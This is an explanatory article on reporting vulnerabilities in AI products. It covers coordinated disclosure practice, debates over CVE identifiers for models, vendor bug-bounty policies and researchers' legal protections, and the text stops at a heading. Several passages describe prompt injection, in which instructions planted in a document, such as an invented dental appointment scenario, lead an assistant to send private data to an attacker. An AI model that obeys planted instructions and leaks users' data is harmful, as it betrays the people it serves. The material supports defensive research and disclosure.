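# Disclosing vulnerabilities in deployed AI products, and studying them in emulated environments

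## What does coordinated disclosure mean for an AI product?

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a weakness in a product privately to the company that makes or operates it, and going public only after that company has had time to respond. The practice developed around conventional software, and security researchers now also use it for AI products such as chatbots, coding assistants, and AI agents (systems in which a language model uses tools to act on files, email or websites). It only partly carries over, because several of its steps work best when someone can locate a bug, repair it and say which version contains the repair. All of that is often hard with AI products.

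Much of the vocabulary comes from *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has passed reports between researchers and companies since 1988. The guide defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. The cause may be a coding error, a design decision or an unforeseen interaction between two systems. The vendor is the company that sells or operates the affected product. A coordinator is a neutral body, such as CERT/CC, that carries messages between researcher and vendor.

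### The life of an ordinary bug

Suppose a researcher notices that a calendar program shows private appointments to strangers. She looks up the vendor's disclosure policy, which contains its published rules for testing the product and reporting problems, and sends the vendor a private report. A useful report gives the affected version and the steps to reproduce the problem, and often includes a proof of concept, which demonstrates that someone can exploit the vulnerability. If the vendor does not answer, or if the same bug affects several companies' products, she can turn to a coordinator.

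The vendor's analysts then try to reproduce the problem and decide how urgent it is. This stage, called validation, has become harder. At a July forum of the CVE Program (2026), which catalogues publicly known vulnerabilities, participants complained of duplicates, false positives and hallucinated findings in reports that people had produced with AI tools. Once the analysts confirm a problem, engineers write and test a patch while everyone involved keeps the details private. This period of secrecy is called the embargo, and CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely the longer it lasts and the more parties know the details.

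When the patch is ready, the vendor publishes an advisory, a public notice that describes the vulnerability and what users should do about it. The advisory often carries a CVE identifier, a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the number exists so that different parties can be sure they are discussing the same vulnerability. The researcher can publish her own account at the same time or later. Customers still have to install the patch, so CERT/CC describes disclosure as a process in which the vendor's update often comes somewhere in the middle.

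She could have kept quiet, which gives attackers nothing to copy. CERT/CC lists respectable reasons for doing so, such as the researcher being busy or the product having reached the end of its life. But silence leaves users unable to protect themselves, and someone else could find the same vulnerability. She could also have published everything at once. Users would then learn of the danger immediately and could stop using the product, and the vendor couldn't bury the report. But attackers would learn of it on the same day and hold the advantage until a remedy existed. With coordinated disclosure, users learn of the danger later, but they are more likely to be able to do something about it when they do. CERT/CC offers no formula for the length of that delay. It calls disclosure a "wicked problem", one with incomplete and conflicting requirements, and it treats evidence that attackers already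 exploit a vulnerability as a strong reason to speed up.

### What changes with AI

Prompt injection is text placed in material that an AI system reads, which the system then follows as an instruction. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the minutes of a gardening club. Somebody has written in the minutes that any summary must rhyme, so the assistant returns verse the user never asked for. That result is harmless, but if the assistant can also send email, a planted instruction could make it forward private letters in the same way. CIRCL's *CWE 1427*, a copy of the prompt-injection entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, explains that this happens because developers design language models to treat all instructions as legitimate, which often leaves a model with no way to identify the malicious ones.

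If the same request is run ten times, the summary may rhyme in six of them. A report on an AI product therefore often has to establish a rate, whereas a report on the calendar program only had to show the appointments. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) attributes this difficulty to the expectation that machine-learning models will make mistakes. With a spam filter, for example, the vendor learns almost nothing from one missed message, and even thousands may call for no more than fresh training data. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy way to get past the filter. According to the paper, no single threshold would separate mistakes from problems, because some failures are unacceptable even once.

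Repair is also harder to define. Security engineers distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which reduces the vulnerability's impact but leaves it in place. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, found no known fix for attacks on machine-learning models, only ways to limit the damage. Retraining the gardening-club assistant might reduce the rhyming summaries from six in ten to one in ten, and a filter on incoming documents might catch the cruder instructions. If an embargo is supposed to last until the fix, it is unclear when the embargo ends. CERT/CC's staff concede in *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* that they do not always know what "fixing" an AI vulnerability would mean. Cattell and colleagues also warn that a problem the vendor has resolved in one version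 of a model may return in the next, and they want vendors to keep the reported samples and rerun them periodically.

Most consumer AI products run on the vendor's own computers, so the vendor can change the service for most customers quickly, with nothing for them to install. But users see no version number, as Cattell and colleagues point out, and nobody outside the company can reproduce a problem once the vendor has dealt with it. If an assistant misbehaves on Monday but not on Friday, a researcher may be unable to tell whether the vendor fixed the flaw or changed something unrelated, or whether the flaw is still there and happened not to appear in Friday's runs.

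One model can also be used in many companies' products, and one training method is used for many models. An extreme case arose when CERT/CC published a note on gradient descent, a standard procedure for training neural networks by repeated small corrections. An attacker can craft inputs that classifiers trained this way will mislabel. It was unclear whom CERT/CC should have notified, because the people who devised the algorithm do not run the affected systems. The developers who run them are hard to identify, since an outsider usually cannot tell which products contain such a model.

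### Do AI flaws need their own rules?

Spring and colleagues, who worked at CERT/CC and its parent institute, used the gradient-descent note for a thought experiment about what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. Vulnerability scanning and patching rules both rely on these identifiers. A scanner that recognises a particular version of a web server can look up the identifiers attached to it. When US government rules require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which admits only entries with a CVE identifier.

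The paper first considers assigning the CVE identifier to the algorithm. Under the CVE rules of the time, a flaw in a specification received a single identifier if there was no secure way to use the specification, so one identifier would have covered every system trained by gradient descent. The flaw scored 10.0, the maximum on the standard severity scale, because the reasonable worst case for an algorithm includes a self-driving car crash. The paper suggests that the scale may be at fault. It also identifies a larger problem for customers. Proprietary products rarely reveal their algorithms, so scanners would probably miss the flaw, and an organisation that did find it would have an official vulnerability with no patch to apply.

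Assigning the identifier to a particular trained model looked more practical. The example was a T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from two widely available models for detecting people in images. A trained model has a version and may stay in use for years. Its operators can also be given concrete advice, such as switching to infrared cameras, because a heat pattern is much harder to make than a printed one. There was still no list of the products that contained the model. Because every trained model in 2020 was vulnerable to an attacker who understood its defences, every new release would have carried an open identifier from its first day.

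Disclosure customs would conflict whichever object received the CVE identifier. Machine-learning researchers tended to publish attacks without warning anyone, which the paper calls "zero notification", while most security researchers expected the vendor to hear first. The paper ends without a recommendation. Under a strict reading of the CVE rules, the gradient-descent flaw deserved an identifier, but several CERT/CC analysts preferred to treat it as a category of weakness that engineers should avoid. Prompt injection has since been given such a category, which was added to the weakness catalogue in 2024, according to the history in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* (2024).

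Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee consider the word "vulnerability" too narrow. An image generator that draws every surgeon as a man violates no security policy, but its users may well want to know about it. Cattell et al. define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope the developer set for the model, and they propose a parallel process, coordinated flaw disclosure, to deal with flaws. The word "flaw" is also used more broadly to cover vulnerabilities, safety failures and other undesirable behaviour.

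Their process starts from a model card, a document in which the vendor states what the system is for, how well it should perform and which known problems it does not expect to solve within a year. A user who sees the system depart from the card submits the inputs and outputs that show it. The vendor checks whether the samples support the claim, and then whether the behaviour breaches the card. If the vendor rejects the report, the user can appeal to an independent panel, which may inspect confidential data that the vendor would not show the user. This access matters when the vendor replies that the samples are unrepresentative.

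The obvious weakness is that vendors write the cards. One of the authors' sample scope statements describes a language model with no protections and excludes prompt injection, and a vendor that wanted few valid reports could write many like it. As a partial answer, the authors suggest a "common use" clause, which brings a use into scope once enough people have adopted it, whatever the vendor intended. They admit that the panel differs greatly from CVE practice, and in 2024 they could cite a planned pilot but no results.

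NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, a post from September 2025, takes the opposite view. It argues that a CVE identifier belongs only where a weakness in a product violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and that a model responding to a manipulative input is still doing the calculation its developer trained it to do. NVIDIA compares the model to a database that returns private records because a website passed on a visitor's hostile query without filtering it. The database worked as designed, and the vulnerability is in the website. NVIDIA makes one exception, for a model deliberately backdoored by tampering with its training data, because the compromised file is a specific object that people can track. The company makes AI products and has an interest in how many of them receive CVE identifiers.

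The rule gives sensible answers for the gardening-club assistant. Writing a summary in verse breaks no security guarantee, so it gets no identifier. Forwarding private letters breaches confidentiality, so the email assistant gets one, even if the model inside it performed its calculations correctly.

Practice has moved toward NVIDIA's position on this point. When the CVE Board (2025) discussed a draft playbook for AI products that October, the working group behind it stressed that most problems arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. GitLab, which sells a software development platform, already handles prompt injection through ordinary CVE records. A February 2025 record in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* pages describes a flaw through which an attacker could extract the contents of a private work item, and it lists the affected versions. In an October 2026 record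 in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* pages, GitLab tells customers which versions to install.

Those records work because GitLab's customers can check a version number, which users of a hosted agent usually cannot do. NVIDIA's rule also does not specify where to report harmful behaviour that breaks no security guarantee. It directs reports away from the model's developer, even though the developer may be the only party able to retrain a model whose weakness many applications inherit.

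So the disagreement is partly about different questions, since NVIDIA is discussing which flaws should get a catalogue number, while Cattell and colleagues are discussing which flaws should be reported and considered. A vulnerability in an AI agent can go through the ordinary disclosure process, with allowance for repeated trials and partial fixes. Bias and safety failures need either a separate process or a wider version of the existing one. After a 2022 workshop, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology favoured experimenting with the wider version. A reporting system called FLARE-AI now attempts something close to that. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* explains that FLARE-AI can pass reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, where specialists review them and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the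 affected companies.

### Studying a product without touching its users

Testing a live service used by real customers can expose a stranger's data or trigger an action that no one can undo, and CERT/CC urges researchers to search for vulnerabilities in ways that minimise harm to others. One way is to use an emulated environment, a laboratory copy of the product or its surroundings with invented data. The phrase "lab-only emulation" describes this practice and is not the name of a formal standard. To study the email assistant, a researcher could connect a language model to a mock tool, in this case a mailbox of invented emails, and test whether a planted instruction leads the model to forward one. No email leaves the laboratory, and she can repeat the trial a hundred times to measure how often the model forwards one. She can also record every step, whereas CERT/CC notes that analysts find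 it difficult to instrument hosted software that somebody else operates. She cannot copy what the vendor keeps hidden, such as its filters or its private instructions to the model, so a failure in the laboratory is a reason to suspect the product but does not prove that the live service would fail in the same way.

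## What do AI companies' disclosure policies require?

A researcher who suspects that a live AI product has a vulnerability, perhaps because a laboratory copy misbehaved, needs to read the vendor's disclosure policy before testing the product. Many policies also cover when she may discuss her findings in public, and some vendors pay for valid reports through a bug bounty.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, compared the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors up to August 2025. Most vendors did not mention AI in their policies. Those that did usually accepted reports of leaked data and rejected reports of false or offensive answers. Some of the largest vendors have changed their rules since then. The biggest change came in March 2026, when OpenAI began paying for reports of some safety problems that do not count as security vulnerabilities.

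### What 264 vendors publish

Piao and colleagues drew their sample from product lists by Gartner, a market research company whose customers consult the lists when buying software. They took nine AI categories, including coding assistants, generative AI applications and providers of the underlying models, and counted each company once. They left out firms that only put a chatbot on their website. They then looked for each company's policy in security.txt files (standard website files with instructions for reporting vulnerabilities), on the main bug bounty platforms and through web searches, and checked the results against the company's own site. They may have missed a few policies, but they expect that a researcher with a bug to report would have had the same difficulty finding them.

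Researchers found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies, or 36%. Another 21 companies gave only an email address or something similar. About 16% accepted reports under written rules without paying for them, and 40% ran a bug bounty. Only 8% of model providers had no channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data science and machine learning platforms. The researchers suggest that outsiders may find those platforms harder to reach and attack than a public chatbot.

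Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI problems or AI products in their policies. The rest may still accept reports about them. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, did not mention AI in its policy but had patched a vulnerability that let a prompt injection run code on a user's machine. Other companies take reports through HackerOne or Bugcrowd, two bug bounty platforms whose submission forms now include AI categories. A researcher can select one of those categories without knowing whether the company will accept the report. Just seven companies explicitly refused AI reports, and one, the bank Nubank, described its refusal as temporary.

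To compare the 168 policies they had collected, Piao and colleagues divided each one into 15 elements:

- where to send a report, and how to write it
- which systems are in scope, and which are out
- which vulnerabilities are eligible, and which are not
- how to conduct tests, and which actions are prohibited
- when the researcher may disclose the finding
- how the company sets rewards, and how quickly it promises to respond
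- which laws the researcher must obey, and whether the company offers safe harbor (a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research)
- who may take part
- a general statement of the company's commitment to security

The 15-element framework expands an earlier one that had 12 elements. It adds response times and reporting channels, and splits the old category of legal clauses into legal compliance and safe harbor. Nearly 40% of the companies covered fewer than six of the 15 elements, and 6% covered all of them.

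Policies that mentioned AI were more complete than those that did not: 88% listed the systems in scope (versus 49%), 79% listed ineligible vulnerabilities (versus 41%), 65% included response times (versus 31%), and 67% included safe harbor (versus 18%). Mentioning AI probably did not cause the difference, since a company with an experienced security team is likely both to write a fuller policy and to think of AI sooner.

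The gap was much smaller for disclosure guidelines, which appeared in 56% of the policies that mentioned AI and 50% of the others. Nearly half of the policies that mentioned AI therefore contained no guidance on when researchers could publish.

### Which AI problems count

In the policies that mentioned AI, Piao and colleagues counted 140 statements about whether a type of AI problem was in scope: 94 placed it in scope and 46 placed it out of scope. The types most relevant here are below, with percentages calculated from the counts.

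| Type of problem | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Actions beyond a user's permissions | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a vendor's model) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (tampering with training data) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 | 27% |
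| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The paper's text sometimes gives 17% for hallucination and 42% for harmful output, which do not match its own counts. The counts are also small, so if one more company had accepted hallucinations instead of rejecting them, the share accepting them would have doubled to 29%.

Vendors generally accept a problem readily when its name describes a broken security guarantee, such as one customer reading another's data. They are less consistent when the name describes a technique, and they reject many complaints about what a model wrote. This pattern is close to the test that NVIDIA proposed for CVE identifiers. It suggests that a researcher's finding is more likely to be in scope if described as "the assistant sends a user's appointments to a stranger" than as "the assistant is open to prompt injection", although both may describe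 the same event.

Vendors' priorities differ from the problems that reach the news. Piao and colleagues matched the vendors they studied to about 320 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the vendors accepted reports about these problems. The comparison is biased, as Piao and colleagues acknowledge. The database relies heavily on press reports, and journalists are more likely to notice a chatbot's false claim about an election than a data leak that the vendor quietly fixed.

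Vendors had not agreed on whether to pay more or less for AI vulnerabilities than for conventional ones. The paper found 33 bug bounties with public reward information for AI vulnerabilities. Twenty paid the same for AI and conventional vulnerabilities, nine generally paid more for AI vulnerabilities, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI vulnerability than for the most severe conventional one.

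### Do the reasons for exclusion hold up?

Some vendors explained why they excluded certain problems. Eight said such reports showed too little impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five said they could not reproduce the behaviour consistently, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch the problem. Google added that jailbreaks affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to prevent completely.

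The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session is convincing when someone gets a chatbot to insult them, because nobody else is harmed. It is weaker when the answer could help the user hurt other people, and OpenAI's practice reflects this. The company excludes jailbreaks from its public bounties but runs private campaigns on biological risk. Its current bio bug bounty requires researchers to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

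Duplicate reports are also a practical reason to keep jailbreaks out of a public bounty. Bounties usually pay the first person to report each bug, and it is hard to tell whether differently worded jailbreaks exploit the same weakness or different ones. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes plans for grants to selected researchers to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to classify their impact and recognise duplicates.

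"Expected behaviour" is the least useful of the explanations because the vendor decides what to expect. Language models commonly follow instructions planted in documents, so prompt injection could also be called expected behaviour. Ten policies accepted reports of it anyway, presumably because it can harm users.

The claim that a flaw cannot be patched has a similar problem. In the November 2025 version of its security bounty rules, OpenAI wrote that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". That fairly describes jailbreaks, but it also describes prompt injection, which OpenAI now pays researchers to report. The lack of a direct fix is a reason to send a report to people who can retrain the model or add a filter, not a reason to consider it worthless, and OpenAI gave researchers a separate form for such reports.

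In its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, as they stood in March 2025, Google stated that abuse risks are often inherent to product features. It was explaining that it might not want to remove a feature that people could abuse, but that the feature would need protection against large-scale abuse. The programme paid up to $13,337 for reports of such risks. Piao and colleagues took their title from Google's statement, but in their discussion they present it instead as a reason for excluding harmful content. The rules did exclude jailbreaks and hallucinations, but Google described these as content produced in the user's own session, for which it already had another reporting channel.

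The demand for reproducibility is better justified, because a vendor cannot investigate behavior it never observes. But an unreliable attack can still be dangerous if the attacker can easily repeat it. Suppose a planted instruction works in one attempt out of ten. If ten people's assistants read it, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one assistant follows it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A vendor that requires a high success rate gets reports that its analysts can check quickly, but it misses some attacks that would work often enough to be useful to a criminal.

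Requiring researchers to demonstrate impact is also reasonable, since a vendor's analysts would otherwise spend their time on harmless oddities. But researchers usually may not access anyone else's account, so they have to show that a flaw could harm other users without testing it on them.

### What has changed since the study

The earliest AI entry that Piao and colleagues found in any policy dates from December 2018, when the travel company Tripadvisor told researchers that its AI product was out of scope. Changes remained rare until 2023. In 2024, at least twenty companies revised their AI rules. More than half of the 205 changes in the study concerned scope or eligibility.

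The study placed OpenAI among eight "back channel" vendors, which did not reward reports of AI problems but offered another way to submit them. This was accurate for jailbreaks and hallucinations, which went to the unpaid form, but less accurate for agents. OpenAI's security rules excluded the content of prompts and responses unless the problem also had a directly verifiable security impact on a service in scope, so a prompt injection that exposed private data might have earned a reward even at the time.

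OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for problems that pose a real risk of abuse or harm but don't meet the definition of a security vulnerability. The programme covers attacks in which third-party text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or take a harmful action. OpenAI requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. It also accepts reports of agents doing disallowed things on OpenAI's own website at scale, models revealing proprietary information related to their reasoning, and ways around account restrictions such as bans. Other harmful actions by its agents can qualify if the harm is plausible and material.

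Jailbreaks remain out of scope. OpenAI's examples include jailbreaks that produce rude language or information that anyone could easily find with a search engine. OpenAI may still, at its discretion, reward a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and the company could take specific steps to fix it. The second condition is based on the older argument about discrete fixes.

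According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, OpenAI's programme covers agentic products including the Atlas browser, Codex and Operator. Researchers can earn up to $7,500 for severe problems they can reproduce consistently, if they also recommend clear steps for dealing with them.

In October 2025, shortly after the study's cut-off, Google moved AI reports from its abuse programme to a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program, which Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*. A problem is in scope if interaction with a language model or other generative AI system is an integral part of it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. The best-paid products include Google Search, the Gemini apps, Gmail and Calendar. For these flagship products, SecurityWeek reports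 a top reward of $20,000 for attacks that modify a victim's account or data, and $15,000 for extracting sensitive data. Bonuses for good reports can raise the maximum to $30,000.

Press accounts differ on whether Google's new AI bug bounty programme covers prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine lists it with jailbreaks among the excluded problems, while TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists it among the vulnerabilities covered. They could both be right. Under its earlier abuse rules, Google accepted a prompt injection that the victim could not see if it changed the victim's account or belongings, but excluded manipulation that only produced bad content in the user's own session. The new programme probably makes a similar distinction, since its most serious category is attacks that change a victim's account or data.

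Both companies have also made it less important for researchers to decide whether they have found a safety or a security problem. The teams that run OpenAI's two bounties can pass reports to each other. At Google, a single panel checks each report against the abuse and security reward tables and pays the higher amount.

The study describes Anthropic and Microsoft only as of August 2025. It placed both among nine "active supporters", vendors that encouraged AI reports and explained how they would assess them. Anthropic asked for reports of any safety concern about its Claude models. It had also expanded its bug bounty to cover the safeguards around those models, an area most vendors left out by excluding jailbreaks. Microsoft published a separate severity table for AI systems and revised its AI rules more often than any other vendor in the sample, mostly to adjust how it set rewards. In 2023,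 Microsoft and Google were among the first to accept reports of model extraction. The study does not give Anthropic's or Microsoft's testing or publication rules, so the comparison below covers only OpenAI and Google.

### What to send, what not to do, and when to publish

In a February 2025 version of its general bounty rules, Google asks for version numbers, reproduction steps, a proof of concept and a short analysis of the impact. If the researcher also identifies the root cause and proposes a patch or mitigation, Google multiplies the reward by 1.5. A poor report earns half the standard amount. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google's AI programme uses the same multipliers and requires researchers to verify their findings and explain the threat in plain language. If a hosted assistant shows no version number, a careful researcher would record the date and time of each trial instead.

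In 2026, Google changed its Android and Chrome bounties to favour concise reports with only a working demonstration and the material needed to check it, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. The article links this change to the number of reports that people now generate with AI. Another programme, the Internet Bug Bounty, paused new submissions for the same reason. Piao and colleagues had already found two AI vendors with rules on researchers' use of AI, including a requirement to disclose when AI had helped to write a report.

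OpenAI and Google both tell researchers to test only with their own accounts, although OpenAI can authorise exceptions. A researcher who wants to show that an attacker can hijack a victim's agent therefore has to play the victim herself, using a second account. OpenAI's November 2025 security rules also forbid researchers to access, modify or use other people's data, disrupt systems or test anything out of scope. A researcher who comes across someone else's data must stop, report the problem immediately and delete every copy. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty follows the same rules with several additions.

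Google also prohibits denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it stops working), spam and phishing attempts against its employees. It discourages tools that generate very heavy traffic, which makes it harder to run hundreds of trials to measure how often an assistant misbehaves. It recommends using a dedicated test account, because it may disable an account during testing and cannot promise to restore it.

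Agents often connect to other companies' services, commonly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking language models to outside tools and data. OpenAI requires anyone testing MCP risks to comply with the terms of every third party involved, so its permission to test an agent does not cover, for example, the email service that the agent uses.

Some rules are too vague to help researchers much. Piao and colleagues quote a policy that strictly prohibits any action that could harm "our LLM systems". A prompt injection test is an attempt to make such a system misbehave, so a cautious researcher could reasonably wonder whether the policy prohibits tests that the vendor has invited.

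OpenAI and Google differ more on publication. OpenAI requires researchers to keep the details confidential until its security team authorises their release, which it aims to do within 90 days of receiving the report. If OpenAI misses that target, researchers must still wait for authorisation. Google asks for reasonable advance notice and promises in return to respond promptly and fix bugs in a sensible time. Researchers who publish sooner will usually lose the reward, but Google considers each case separately.

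### One leaked appointment under two policies

Suppose a researcher is studying an assistant that can read a user's calendar and send messages. She creates two test accounts, one for a victim and one for an attacker, and enters an invented dental appointment in the victim's calendar. She then uses the attacker's account to share a document containing a planted instruction, and asks the victim's assistant to summarise the document. The assistant sends the appointment to the attacker. She repeats the test 20 times, each in a fresh conversation, and the appointment leaks in 12.

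If the assistant is OpenAI's, the finding appears to qualify for the Safety Bug Bounty. Text from a third party hijacked an agent and caused it to disclose private information, both accounts belonged to the researcher, and the 60% success rate is above the threshold. OpenAI asks that the leaked information be sensitive, so it helps that she chose a medical appointment rather than a public lecture. The appointment is invented, but a real one could be leaked in the same way.

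If the assistant leaks the appointment in only eight of the 20 trials, the finding falls short of OpenAI's requirement, though the result could partly reflect chance. An attack that works half the time would produce fewer than ten leaks in about 41% of such sets of 20 trials. OpenAI does not specify in its announcement how many trials to run, so a researcher with a result near 50% would be wise to run more before submitting it.

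The finding also appears to qualify if the assistant is Google's. The language model is an integral part of the problem, Calendar is a flagship product, and the attack extracts private data. The maximum base reward would be $15,000. In its general rules, Google asks for a reliable way to reproduce a vulnerability but sets no minimum success rate, so eight leaks in 20 attempts would not automatically disqualify the report. That rate could still reduce the payment, because Google lowers rewards for attacks it considers hard to exploit in practice.

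The researcher can make her case to Google with the invented appointment, without using a real person's calendar. Google bases rewards on demonstrated impact, not on what might happen in theory, but it doesn't expect researchers to look at other people's data to show how severe a problem is. It tells them to report the problem as soon as they discover it, and its panel then considers the maximum impact.

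Small changes to the experiment would produce different results:

- **She asks the assistant about her own appointment and it answers her.** Nothing has leaked, so neither company would have a reason to pay.
- **The assistant sends the attacker an appointment that does not exist.** This is a hallucination, which both companies exclude.
- **She uses a colleague's calendar, with the colleague's consent.** She breaks both companies' rules, because the account is not hers. At OpenAI she would need the company's authorisation as well as her colleague's.
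- **The assistant reveals the appointment because of a missing permission check, with no planted instruction.** OpenAI directs such reports to its Security Bug Bounty. Google might treat the problem as an ordinary vulnerability if the language model played no essential part in it.
- **OpenAI's assistant reads a calendar run by another company through MCP.** The finding can still qualify, but the researcher must also obey the calendar company's terms.

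Suppose she wants to publish the original finding a month after reporting it, and the vendor has not replied. At Google she would have to judge whether a month was reasonable notice, and she would probably lose the reward if the panel disagreed. At OpenAI she would be breaking a condition of the programme, even if the company never answered. If OpenAI rejects the report because the assistant leaked the appointment in only eight trials, it is unclear whether the confidentiality rule, which covers "vulnerability details", still applies to the finding.

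## What legal protection does a researcher have?

A researcher who tests an AI product faces three legal risks. Computer-misuse laws prohibit using a computer without its owner's permission. US copyright law prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The vendor's terms of service are a contract, and a researcher who breaks them can lose her account or be sued. A vendor's safe harbor can reduce all three risks, but it binds only the vendor that offers it.

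### What a vendor can waive

The main US computer-misuse law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which covers people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. The copyright rule is Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Breaking either law can lead to a civil lawsuit and, in some cases, a criminal charge.

A vendor's safe harbor protects researchers from civil but not criminal liability, as Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. The vendor can waive its own terms and promise not to sue under either law, but it cannot promise that the government will not prosecute. Its permission still matters in a criminal case because the CFAA offences depend on a lack of authorisation, and the vendor can authorise access to its own computers.

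Permission does not protect a researcher if the content they generate is illegal. Longpre and colleagues warn that in some jurisdictions it can be a crime to knowingly make a model generate certain material, especially images and video, even for research.

### When US prosecutors decline a case

Since May 2022, the Department of Justice has instructed federal prosecutors to decline cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) over good-faith security research. Its CFAA policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability. The researcher must design the work to avoid harming anyone, and must use the results mainly to make that kind of product or its users safer. Someone who looks for vulnerabilities to extort the owner does not qualify.

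The department also will not charge someone with exceeding authorised access solely for breaking the terms of a web service that is open to the public, such as by using a pseudonym or creating a fictional account. If the researcher who studied the leaked dental appointment registered her attacker account under an invented name, she may have broken the vendor's terms, but that alone would not lead to a CFAA charge under the policy. She could be charged for opening a stranger's account, or for continuing after the vendor had sent her an unambiguous written demand to stop, because the department would then consider her unauthorised.

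The Justice Department's charging policy gives researchers weaker protection than a law would. The department states that the policy creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that the policy also has no effect on civil lawsuits.

The policy fits some AI research better than other kinds. An assistant that leaks appointments to an attacker has a security vulnerability, so a careful study of it should meet the definition. A study of whether a recruitment assistant ranks women below equally qualified men might not. In January 2026, CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* quoted Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bug bounty platform HackerOne, as saying the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne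 had pressed the department for guidance on AI, and Cohen said companies should act in the meantime.

### Why the Copyright Office refused an AI exemption

Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers exemptions from Section 1201, which already protects security research. AI researchers asked for similar protection for studies of bias and other harmful output, but in October 2024 the Office recommended against it. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted the Office's recommendations in full, according to the Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

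The Office accepted that the research was important but concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption from Section 1201 would not change. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the Office thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to act. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, had supported one for AI.

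The refusal was partly good news for researchers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the Office considered three common practices to fall outside Section 1201 altogether:

- using prompt injections or jailbreaks to get past a model's safeguards
- opening a new account after a ban
- getting around limits on how quickly a user can send requests

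A researcher who receives a legal threat over one of these practices can cite the Office's reasoning in her defence. But she has no exemption, and the reasoning applies only to Section 1201. Opening a new account after a ban may still break the vendor's terms, and it could also expose her to a CFAA charge if the ban came with a clear written demand to stay off the service.

Breaking encryption or digital rights management (software that restricts copying and use) probably remains illegal under Section 1201 when the research has a purpose other than security. The next regular round of exemptions is due in 2027.

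### The unfinished reform in the United Kingdom

The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* prohibits unauthorised access to computer material and has no specific defence for good-faith security research. Security minister Dan Jarvis promised in December 2025 to add one for researchers who follow certain safeguards, as Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* (2025) reported. The government then included an update of the Act in the legislative plans it announced in the King's Speech of May 2026.

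The defence may be very narrow. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* cites anonymous sources briefed on the plans, who said it would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to be British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council, an accreditation that about 300 people held. They would also have to carry out the tests personally and stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal.

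A defence on those terms would be of little use for studying AI agents. Sharing a document with an assistant is not scanning, and a researcher who had to stop at the first leak could not measure how often the assistant leaks. It is also unclear whether someone who uses an AI agent to run the tests has carried them out personally.

The reform has not yet reached Parliament. *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026) reported in late November that the government was expected to introduce it in a National Security Bill in 2027. The National Security (State Threats) Bill, which ministers introduced in June 2026, is a separate bill about foreign states. Until the law changes, a researcher in the UK has to rely on the vendor's permission or hope that prosecutors decide that a prosecution would not be in the public interest.

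### The 2024 proposal for two safe harbors

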